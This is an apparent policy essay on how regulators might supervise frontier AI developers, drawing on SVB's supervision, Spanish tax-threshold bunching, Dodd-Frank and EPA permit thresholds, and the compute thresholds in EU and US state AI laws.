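Supervisors took 18 months to give SVB its first large-bank rating after it changed tiers, and the bank failed less than seven months later. Nobody had planned for the move, so supervisors started building a team only after SVB had crossed the threshold. Examiners' hours at the bank had fallen between 2017 and 2019, while it was growing fast. They stayed low as it approached $100 billion, partly because senior officials worried that supervisors would apply large-bank rules too early.

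The old rating also made it harder for the new team to act. In autumn 2021 the team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but officials decided they didn't yet have enough evidence to overturn a "satisfactory" that was only a few months old. The bank therefore kept its reputation as a well-run small firm after it moved into the new tier. But according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, its risk controls hadn't been good enough even for a $50 billion bank.

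Changing SVB's tier earlier might not have saved it. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, including the six on liquidity from 16 months before. Supervisors had found many of the problems but failed to make the bank fix them quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers worked with hindsight and had less than seven weeks.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended a quicker way of moving growing banks to large-bank supervision (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). The Federal Reserve suggested a "portfolio entrance exam" for banks growing quickly towards a higher tier. An AI regulator could adopt both ideas, and could also have the team taking over a developer rate it from scratch.

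### What extra hours achieve

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are in trouble, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with banks that get less can make supervision look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used the Federal Reserve's time records to look for reasons a bank got more or fewer hours that had nothing to do with its own condition. For instance, a bank gets less attention when other banks in its district need more, because they share the same examiners.

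In the 2021 version of the study, which covers about 770 banking groups between 1998 and 2014, doubling examiner hours at a bank cut its chance of severe stress (failing or getting one of the two worst ratings) the next year by 2.3 percentage points on average. The usual chance was 5.3%. The reduction was close to zero at banks with the best rating and about 8 points at banks rated 3 or worse on the five-point scale.

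Supervisory hours rose roughly in line with a bank's size. They also rose with risk, and a bank rated 3 got about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1. But a bank that was 10% larger needed only about 6% more hours to be kept equally safe. On that estimate, one $200 billion bank needs about three-quarters of the hours that two $100 billion banks need together.

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors shifted attention to large banks. Supervisory hours rose by about 90% at banks with more than $10 billion and fell by more than 20% at smaller ones, after allowing for size and risk. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift made small banks riskier by more than it made large banks safer, so the average bank became more likely to get into trouble.

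That doesn't make the shift a mistake, because the average counts every bank equally. Suppose a regulator oversees ten small banks, whose failures would each cost 1, and one large bank, whose failure would cost 100. It moves some examiners to the large bank, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each small bank fails | 5% | 6% |
| Chance that the large bank fails | 2% | 1.5% |
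| Expected number of failures | 0.52 | 0.615 |
| Expected damage | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The number of failures rises, but the damage falls. Whether the real shift was worthwhile depends on how much worse a large failure is than a small one, which the study does not establish.

Eisenbach (2016) reports that when some banks are in distress, supervisors make time for them by cutting hours at small banks but not at large ones. An AI regulator that wants to keep checking smaller developers during a serious incident has to set aside staff for them in advance.

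Eisenbach and colleagues also roughly estimated that a 1% increase in the supervision budgets of the Federal Reserve and two other agencies would cost about $47 million a year and prevent about $270 million in bankruptcy costs. The figures are uncertain, but the estimated benefit exceeds the cost by enough to suggest that the agencies had too few examiners.

### Similar banks in different districts

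The Federal Reserve's twelve districts provide another test, because their boundaries reflect where the banking centres were in 1913 and each district supervises its own banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A $26 billion bank is therefore the top priority in St Louis but would be a minor one in New York.

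*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. It matched banks among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere that weren't near the top of their own district. In a 2019 version of the study, the banks among the largest in their district got more than twice as many supervisory hours as their size, complexity and risk would predict.

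Bad loans made up a 15 to 25% smaller share of lending at the banks that received more attention, and those banks' earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They didn't grow more slowly or make lower profits. Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out other differences between the districts, such as how much competition the banks faced. Still, their results agree with those that Eisenbach and colleagues reached partly by other methods.

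The study also suggests that officials pay most attention to the largest firms on their own list. If an AI regulator divides thirty developers among three teams, each team may concentrate on its own two or three largest, even if another team's fourth-largest is more dangerous, so someone has to compare developers across the teams.

Rapid growth didn't reliably attract examiners, perhaps because fast-growing companies often look successful. In one of the study's analyses, faster-growing banks got fewer hours than others of the same size. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for supervisors' ratings and other factors. This is weak evidence, but it fits what happened at SVB.

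### When the probability is a guess

Multiplying impact by probability works reasonably well for ordinary banks because enough of them get into trouble that supervisors can measure how often it happens. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so an AI regulator has no failure rate to measure. It has to ask experts to estimate the probability, and their estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

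Suppose the worst accident at a leading developer would cost €100 billion, and three experts put the chance of it this year at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The developer's score is €10 million, €100 million or €1 billion, depending on the expert. A smaller developer has a 5% chance of causing €1 billion of damage, so its score is €50 million. The leading developer is therefore anywhere from a fifth to twenty times as urgent as the smaller one.

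Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem. The average probability is 0.37%, which gives a score of €370 million, and 90% of that comes from the most pessimistic expert. If she changed her estimate from 1% to 0.5%, the score would fall by almost half. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how far the regulator trusts one person's guess.

A probability estimate can also be low because nobody has looked very hard, as with the consultants in the earlier tax example. At Northern Rock, lighter supervision made it less likely that anyone would find out the estimate was wrong.

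A regulator can protect itself by setting a minimum level of scrutiny based on impact alone, and using probability only to increase it. A developer whose model could help cause a disaster would then keep its permanent team however careful it seemed. Some of the team's time would be wasted if the developer really was safe. In the American data, hours spent at the best-rated banks did almost nothing to reduce distress, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors already gave safe banks more weight than would minimise distress at the average bank. That waste seems acceptable for four or five developers, but would be hard to justify for thirty.

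Impact is also harder to estimate for AI developers than for banks. A bank's balance sheet gives a rough idea of how much damage its failure would do, but a developer with 200 employees could release a model that does as much harm as one from a company a hundred times larger. A regulator should therefore base the minimum on what a developer's models can do rather than on the company's size.

### Permanent teams for a few AI developers

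The legal scholar Peter Wills has made the fullest case for supervising AI developers in this way. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion about how to act on it. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings, and they could delay a release if they found a serious risk. The law would give them this access by forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer agreed to supervision.

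He mainly argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Legislators who write a rule today have to guess what will be dangerous in three years, whereas supervisors can learn as they go, starting with informal advice and becoming stricter if the risks turn out to be real. Supervisors can also see models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released, which would have been useful before the break-ins of 2026.

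There are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to give each one a dedicated team. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts between three and six American companies at the frontier. Five teams of 15, the size of the team that supervised SVB, would need 75 people, more than the roughly seventy in the EU AI Office's two main units. Five teams of four would need 20 people and leave about fifty for every other developer and duty. Four people couldn't match a Federal Reserve team, but after a year they would know far more about a developer than a visiting inspector could learn in a week.

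The team should stay with the company rather than a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as organisations. A developer may replace its main model several times a year, while its managers, security practices and testing habits change more slowly.

The AI Act allows only part of this. The AI Office can request information and evaluate models, but its staff would need the developer's consent or a change in the law to attend a developer's meetings regularly.

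### Who checks the supervisors

Wills acknowledges that supervisors can abuse their discretion. They may treat similar companies differently for no good reason, or be captured by the industry. Their remit may expand until it distracts them from the worst risks, and the secrets they hold will attract hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation would work, the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that aim. He thinks frontier AI meets this test.

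Banking hasn't settled accountability either. Tarullo (2026) points out that the US banking agencies have made clear their guidance isn't legally binding, but have said little about how supervision should fit with the rules. A bank may therefore be unsure whether it can refuse a supervisor's request. AI developers would have the same problem unless the regulator told them which requests were orders and which were advice.

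Requiring supervisors to prove more before they act can delay or prevent action. Federal Reserve staff said that in the years before Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed, they were under pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show due process. As a result, they spent longer collecting evidence and sometimes took no action. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found it difficult to judge how much this had affected SVB, but they thought it had played a part.

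A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring less evidence to investigate a developer than to punish it. A team could ask for a developer's test logs on a reasonable suspicion, as long as it wrote the suspicion down. It would need much stronger evidence to fine the developer, and the developer could appeal. The standard for delaying a release would be somewhere between the two, because a delay can cost a developer a lot of money but a dangerous release may be impossible to undo.

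Wills's list of safeguards includes horizontal examinations, which would help to prevent teams from becoming too lenient. The regulator could ask five developers the same questions about how they contain models during tests, then have people from outside the five teams read all the answers to see whether one team had been accepting excuses that the others wouldn't. The list also includes appointing a devil's advocate, who at Northern Rock could have asked the panel what would happen if other banks stopped lending.

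### How far an annual review lags

Regulators that sort firms into tiers usually check their sizes at fixed intervals. Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled in about two years. AI developers can grow much faster, and their growth may also be harder to track if some deliberately stay just below a tier's size threshold.

Suppose stricter supervision begins at a size of 100, measured in computing power, users or anything else the regulator chooses. A developer has a size of 60 in January. The regulator checks again a year later, and then needs six months to put together a team.

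| Size doubles every | Developer crosses the line after | Regulator finds out | Size at the next review | Size when the team is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 11 months | 1 month later | 104 | 138 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 7.6 months later | 240 | 480 |
| 4 months | 2.9 months | 9.1 months later | 480 | 1,360 |

An annual review works tolerably well for a firm growing as fast as Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) did. A developer that doubles in size every four months would be at nearly fourteen times the size threshold before anyone was ready to supervise it. Six months is also an optimistic estimate of how long supervisors need to prepare, since SVB waited 18 months for its first large-bank rating.

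The regulator can instead start preparing before a developer reaches the line. If T is the line, d the number of months in which the developer doubles, and L the longest delay between the developer reaching the early-warning size and the team being ready, then preparation has to start at a size of

T / 2^(L/d)

If the regulator reviews developers once a year and needs six months to prepare, L is 18 months. For a developer that doubles every six months, the early-warning size is then 12.5, and the regulator would have to prepare for many companies that never get near the line of 100. If it checks every three months and needs three months to prepare, L falls to six months and the early-warning size rises to 50. The quarterly check could be a short form, and the regulator could save most of the preparation time by keeping a few experienced people free to start with a new developer immediately.

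The formula assumes steady growth, but a developer can jump a tier with a single new model. A small company that has spent two years raising money may look unchanged at every quarterly check until it releases a model as capable as the leaders'. The regulator should have developers give notice before they start a very large training run, and hold the entrance exam while the model is still in training.

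## Spain's large-taxpayer unit: firms that stay just below the line

A firm that knows where stricter supervision begins can try to stay out of it. In 1995, Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to supervise companies with yearly revenue above about €6 million more strictly. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that an unusual number of companies then reported revenue just under that figure. The paper uses company accounts from 1995 to 2007, with 285,570 yearly records of firms reporting revenue between €3 million and €9 million.

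Companies on both sides of the line paid the same taxes and filed the same forms, and the authority's computers checked every company's return against the records of its trading partners and banks. The difference was that the large-taxpayer unit had more and better-qualified auditors per company to follow up on the results. According to the working-paper version by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), the unit still had only about 125 of these auditors for some 30,000 companies, and made intensive checks on about 11% of the companies each year.

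The line stayed the same while prices rose and the economy grew. The number of companies above it increased from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, but the unit's staff hardly changed, so each auditor had about three times as many companies.

### Measuring the crowd below the line

Some firms will always have revenue just under €6 million. To measure bunching, researchers have to estimate how many there would be if the line didn't exist:

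1. They sort firms into narrow bands of revenue and count the firms in each.
2. They fit a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the bands close to the line, where firms may have reacted to it.
3. They extend the curve across the gap. This gives the counterfactual distribution, meaning the number of firms to expect in each band without the line.
4. They add up the extra firms below the line (the excess mass) and the absent firms above it (the missing mass). If firms have only moved from one side to the other, the two totals should match, so the researchers widen the gap until they do.

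Here is an invented example with the line at €6 million.

| Reported revenue (€ million) | Firms expected | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 5.7 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 5.7 to 5.8 | 104 | 112 | +8 |
| 5.8 to 5.9 | 102 | 122 | +20 |
| 5.9 to 6.0 | 100 | 162 | +62 |
| 6.0 to 6.1 | 98 | 58 | −40 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | 96 | 66 | −30 |
| 6.2 to 6.3 | 94 | 80 | −14 |
| 6.3 to 6.4 | 92 | 86 | −6 |
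| 6.4 to 6.5 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 90 more firms than expected just below the line and 90 fewer than expected just above it. A €100,000 band of revenue would normally hold about 100 firms, so 90 firms would fill a band about €90,000 wide. Economists use that width to estimate how much the average firm near the line lowers its reported revenue, including firms that don't lower it at all. Only 41% of the expected firms are missing from the first band above the line, so economists divide €90,000 by 41% to get an estimate of about €220,000 for the firms that did react.

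In Spain, firms near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by an average of €121,000, or 2%, according to the appendix by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017). That average includes firms that did not react; those that did lowered their reported revenue by at least €382,000, or about 6%. Estimates of the average ranged from €106,000 to €151,000 depending on how the researchers drew the curve, though the bunching itself is not in doubt. About 250 firms a year were involved, according to the working paper.

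The method counts the extra firms but can't identify them. In the invented example, 100 of the 162 firms just below the line would have been there anyway. An inspector who picked one of the 162 at random and accused it of avoiding the line would be wrong about 62% of the time.

Spanish firms didn't bunch below a separate revenue line that gave smaller companies a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, except in 2004, when it coincided with the large-taxpayer unit's line. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that many firms thought closer monitoring would cost them a lot. But for most of the period the lower rate covered only about the first €90,000 of profit, so it was worth at most around €4,500 a year. The comparison therefore supports only the fairly weak claim that firms feared the auditors more than they wanted €4,500 a year.

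### Why builders reacted more than restaurants

Firms cut their reported revenue most in sectors that sell mainly to other businesses. The average cut was €203,000 in specialised construction and €161,000 in transport, compared with €95,000 in restaurants and hotels and €81,000 in retail. Across 16 sectors, each additional ten percentage points of sales to consumers was associated with a cut about €7,000 smaller.

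A business that buys building work keeps the invoice so it can claim the cost against its own taxes, and an auditor can compare that invoice with what the builder reported. A restaurant customer who pays cash has no reason to keep the receipt, so a better auditor finds little more than an ordinary one. Restaurants may well hide more income in total, but they have less to lose by moving to the stricter unit.

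Firms therefore worry most about extra inspectors where there are records for the inspectors to check. If the same is true of AI, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company will have more reason to avoid a stricter tier than one that owns its data centre, even if the developer with its own data centre is more dangerous.

### Did the firms shrink or hide their sales?

A company can report lower revenue because it sold less or because it lied. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at firms' reported spending to tell which was more likely. Suppose a company really has revenue of €6.4 million, spends €5 million on materials and pays €0.7 million in wages.

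| What the company does | Reported revenue | Materials, share of revenue | Wages, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | €6.4 million | 78% | 11% |
| Hides €0.5 million of sales | €5.9 million | 85% | 12% |
| Also pays €0.15 million of wages in cash | €5.9 million | 85% | 9% |

If firms stay below the line by really producing less, they need less of both materials and labour. In the researchers' model, these firms are more productive than the firms already just below it, so materials and wages should both be smaller shares of reported sales just below the line than just above it. If firms only hide sales, both shares should be higher just below the line. If they also hide wages to avoid payroll tax, the materials share should be higher and the wage share lower.

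The Spanish accounts fit the last pattern. Firms just below the line reported spending almost 80% of revenue on materials and 10% on wages, while firms above it reported 78% and 11%. This is good evidence that the firms didn't all simply shrink, though some may have. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez don't claim that it measures how much each cause contributed.

Firms below the line also reported less of their revenue as taxable profit, about 5% compared with 6% above it. The gap persisted far from the line, where no firm had a reason to bunch, so closer monitoring seems to have made larger firms report more of their profit. The researchers roughly estimate that adding one more company to the unit would cost €250 to €333 a year and save at least €3,300 in resources that firms waste on evasion. That supports lowering the line, but firms would then have a reason to stay just below the new one.

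### Four ways to be below a line

Besides shrinking or lying about its size, a firm can stay below the line by splitting its business. It may also be there for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

| How the firm comes to be below | What it has done | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | Turned down work or grown more slowly | Its purchases and staff fell too, and internal plans mention the line |
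| False reporting | Reported less than it really did | Records held by customers or suppliers disagree with its own |
| Splitting or relabelling | Moved part of the business into another company or category | The parts share owners, staff or equipment, and separated shortly before the line |
| Being there anyway | Nothing | Its growth didn't change near the line, and older plans show the same size |

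Under the Spanish rules, a firm could stay below the line by splitting into smaller companies. The line applied to each legal company, or to a group that filed taxes together, and a group could file together only if the parent owned at least 75% of each subsidiary. A company with revenue of €5 million could therefore stay out of the unit even if it belonged to a much larger corporate group. The tax authority has reported that some firms split to avoid the line, but nobody has measured how many.

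Whether a real reduction is a problem depends on what the line measures. A factory that cuts its smoke to stay below a pollution line has done what the law was meant to achieve, but the public gains nothing when a company turns down customers to stay below a revenue line.

### Banks that grow more slowly

American banks are an example of real reduction. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, gave banks new duties when their assets passed certain thresholds. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that a bank with more than $10 billion in assets faced consumer-protection examinations, annual stress tests and a cap on the fees it could charge shops for card payments. Stricter rules applied at $50 billion and $250 billion.

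Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below those thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest. That makes sense, because a bank with limited room to grow would want to use it for its most profitable loans.

CTMfile reports that only about 100 of some 5,900 US banks had more than $10 billion in assets, so not many banks were close enough to the line to be affected. Some banks that crossed it may have waited until they could do so through a large merger, which spreads the cost of the new duties over more business. A supervisor could then see no change at a bank for years, find it well above the line, and be as unprepared as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were for that bank's growth.

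Firms' behaviour near a line can also show what the rules cost them. If a bank gives up $3 million a year in profit to stay below the line, it must expect the extra duties to cost at least that much. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this idea to estimate the costs of the Dodd-Frank Act. They found that the costs were substantial, but much lower than the banks' own estimates. An AI regulator should therefore be sceptical when developers tell it what a stricter tier would cost them.

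### Plants that agree to a limit

US air-pollution law lets plants openly choose to stay below a regulatory threshold. A "major source", usually a plant that could emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, has to meet expensive requirements. A plant that could emit 150 tons can avoid them by accepting a permit that limits it to 95, which makes it a "synthetic minor" source. Regulators can take action against it if it exceeds the limit.

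In 2019 there were 27,498 of these plants and only 12,282 major sources, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021). This arrangement has a clear advantage over Spain's because the regulator knows which plants are staying below the threshold on purpose, and each has accepted a limit that the regulator can enforce.

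But the regulator has to be able to check that limit. The inspector general's staff read 16 permits for natural gas plants in Colorado and Oklahoma, which contained 529 limits. For 102 of them, the documents didn't give enough information to tell whether the limit was technically accurate. And 55 limits came with too little monitoring to show whether the pollution controls worked as the plant had assumed.

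The EPA expects state and local agencies to inspect plants with limits at 80% or more of the major-source line at least once every five years. In *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024), the EPA Office of Inspector General found 18 plants in Texas and 109 around Los Angeles that seemed to qualify. Over about six years, inspectors hadn't visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the California ones. Neither agency had kept a list of such plants, and Texas pointed out that no law required it to. An agency that creates a category for firms just below the line also has to assign someone to monitor those firms.

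### Remedies and what they cost

A regulator can phase in stricter duties as developers grow, rather than imposing them all at one size. Suppose the duties cost a developer €2 million a year and begin at a size of 100. A developer at 99 could earn an extra €1.5 million a year by growing to 105, but the duties would cost more than that, so it stays at 99. If the cost instead rises evenly from zero at a size of 80 to €2 million at 120, growing from 99 to 105 adds only €0.3 million in costs, so the developer grows.

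US bank regulators moved in this direction in 2019, when they replaced one category of large banks with four. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) found in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* that bunching fell, though part of the fall may have come from raising the old $50 billion line rather than from the steps. A slope also brings firms in at a smaller size. In the example, a developer at 90 pays €0.5 million instead of nothing. Some duties, such as incident reporting, can't rise gradually, but the chance of inspection can. A regulator could inspect 10% of developers at a size of 80 and raise the rate steadily to 50% at 120.

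Averaging size over several years prevents a firm from staying below the line by moving a few sales from December to January, but it works badly for firms that grow fast. If a developer's size quadruples every year, from 12.5 to 50 to 200, its three-year average is 87.5, which is below a line of 100 even though its current size is 200. The regulator could instead use the largest figure from the past three years. A developer would then enter the stricter tier as soon as it crossed the line and couldn't leave by shrinking for a few months. However, a developer that had really become smaller would stay in that tier too long.

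Counting affiliated companies together gives a firm less reason to split itself up. But the regulator then has to define affiliation, and any definition creates another line. Under Spain's 75% rule, a parent could keep a subsidiary out of its tax group by owning 74%. A test of who controls the business is harder to avoid but takes more investigation, and it could count two companies together merely because they share an investor.

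Using several criteria helps only if the rule combines them well. If a developer must exceed all three limits to enter the stricter tier, it can stay out by reducing whichever measure is easiest to reduce. If exceeding any one limit is enough, it must get below all three to stay out, but the rule will also cover more harmless companies. Spain used a compromise in a separate rule, which required firms to hire a private auditor if they exceeded two of three limits (on revenue, assets and employees) for two years running. Bunching at that rule's revenue limit, €4.75 million, was smaller than at the large-taxpayer line, but the two rules imposed such different duties that the comparison can't show how much the extra criteria helped.

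A score can combine more facts. Regulators rate the world's most important banks on 12 indicators, including their size, complexity and links to other banks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that the scores don't show a clear point at which a bank becomes systemically important. Officials still have to choose a cutoff, and firms will find it harder to predict which side they are on.

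Unannounced checks on developers below the line deal most directly with false reporting. Suppose five developers report sizes just under the line, and the regulator checks one of them at random each year. If a check exposes a false figure half the time, a developer that lies has a 10% chance of being caught. With a fine of €20 million, its expected penalty is €2 million, which just cancels the gain from lying if avoiding the stricter duties saves it €2 million. The checks don't deter developers from actually shrinking to stay below the line, and they take staff away from inspecting developers above it. If the regulator announces that it checks only developers above 80% of the line, some may settle at 79%, so every developer below the line should face at least a small chance of being checked.

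A line can sometimes encourage honesty. Italy told small firms and self-employed people that their audit risk would drop if they reported revenue above a certain figure, which differed from one taxpayer to another. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2021), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million of these taxpayers' files and found that taxpayers bunched on the low-risk side, where reported revenue was higher. But a taxpayer who has reached the figure has less reason to report anything beyond it.

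### Too few developers for a curve

An AI regulator will have none of this statistical evidence. With thirty developers, it might expect one to be just below a given line. If it found three, the excess could still be chance, which would produce three or more about 8% of the time. Even the expected number would be a guess, because nobody can fit a reliable curve to thirty companies of very different sizes.

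The regulator therefore has to examine each case near the line. Suppose the line is 100 and a developer called Rowan reports a size of 97. The regulator could start with records from Rowan's suppliers, which would expose a false figure. If the records confirm the 97, it could check whether Rowan's owners have another company doing related work. It could then ask for Rowan's plans from the previous year. If they show that Rowan meant to reach 130 and cut back after its lawyers mentioned the line, the reduction is real and probably legal, and the regulator has to judge whether Rowan is also less dangerous at 97. If Rowan had always planned to be at 97, the line didn't affect its size, and being just below it is no reason to inspect Rowan further.

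## Compute and revenue thresholds for AI developers

Rowan's size of 97 could have stood for almost anything. Thresholds in real AI laws are mostly based on the computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and some laws also consider the developer's revenue. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Line for the model | Line for the company |
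|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 10^23, as an indicator | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue, for the strictest duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enforcement starts in January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | Same as California |
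| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 | Tiers by size of developer |

### The wording of the laws

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the 10^23 threshold. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe recordings doesn't count, however much computation went into it.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) explains that the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most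 advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

California defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. National Law Review reports that the most demanding duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a full safety framework, while a developer that meets only the compute threshold publishes a shorter report on each model. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection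 Committee (2025).

New York's original definition set a minimum training cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's answers. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, which the Center for Data Innovation reports Illinois has also matched. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their laws.

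Congress has not enacted a compute threshold for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would initially set one at 10^26 but let the Commerce Department adjust it by rule (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a revised version in November (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

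The EU can change its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with more efficient methods and hardware. An early draft of California's law gave the attorney general a similar power, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

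### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model learns from. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter.

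The main training run for a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But developers do more than one training run, and they may also use another model to write some of the training text. Generating text takes two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training, so a model with 400 billion parameters that writes one trillion tokens uses 0.8 × 10^24 operations.

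| What the developer counts | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^24 | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| Later training on scored answers | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic text that it used | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.13 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic text that it generated and threw away | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.45 × 10^25 |

So the same model is below the threshold or almost 50% above it, depending on which compute is counted. The Commission's guidelines count later training and the generation of synthetic data. California's statute expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training on scored answers), but doesn't mention synthetic data.

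The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. If the invented model had 400 billion parameters but used 100 billion for each token, an outsider who knew only the total would estimate the main run at 3.6 × 10^25, four times the correct figure.

The guidelines let developers use any reasonable method as long as they believe the estimate is within 30% of the true value. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have a true value of 1.17 × 10^25. A model is clearly below the threshold only if its developer reports less than about 7.7 × 10^24.

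### Models made from other models

Distillation can make training compute an unreliable measure of a model's ability. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters generates five trillion tokens, and a student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the student takes 0.9 × 10^24. Even including the synthetic data, the total is about half the EU's threshold, but the student may have acquired much of what the teacher learned in 2 × 10^26 operations of training.

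This matters more if one company made the teacher and another trained the student on answers it got as a customer. New York's original text could have covered the second company, but the amended text covers it only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. If the same company made both models, the teacher already brings it under the law.

A company can also download another developer's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the developer of a new model if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that uses 10^23 operations to teach the model to answer questions about viruses stays far below that threshold, though this training could make the model much more dangerous than a large run on ordinary text would. California's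 threshold applies only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the original developer's computation doesn't count toward the company's total.

### Frontier models below the frontier line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported the figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and an Anthropic employee clarified that the count included later training.

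Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. One example comes from Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters at a time and 120 training tokens for each. The formula then gives 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives 7.3 × 10^25. An informed outsider had thus wrongly put these models over the American threshold by a factor of three, and his new figures are still guesses.

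Anthropic probably remains covered in all three states. Nesov notes that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But California requires the report on each new model only for frontier models, so a Claude model below that threshold wouldn't need one.

The more serious gap is that a company can train a leading model without crossing the compute threshold. Suppose a developer called Willow has revenue of $2 billion and uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as the leaders'. Willow has no duties as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois. Another developer, Larch, used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train an inefficient model in 2025. Larch has since fallen behind, but it is still covered. A regulator in one of these states that used the legal definition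 to choose which developers to inspect would include Larch and miss Willow.

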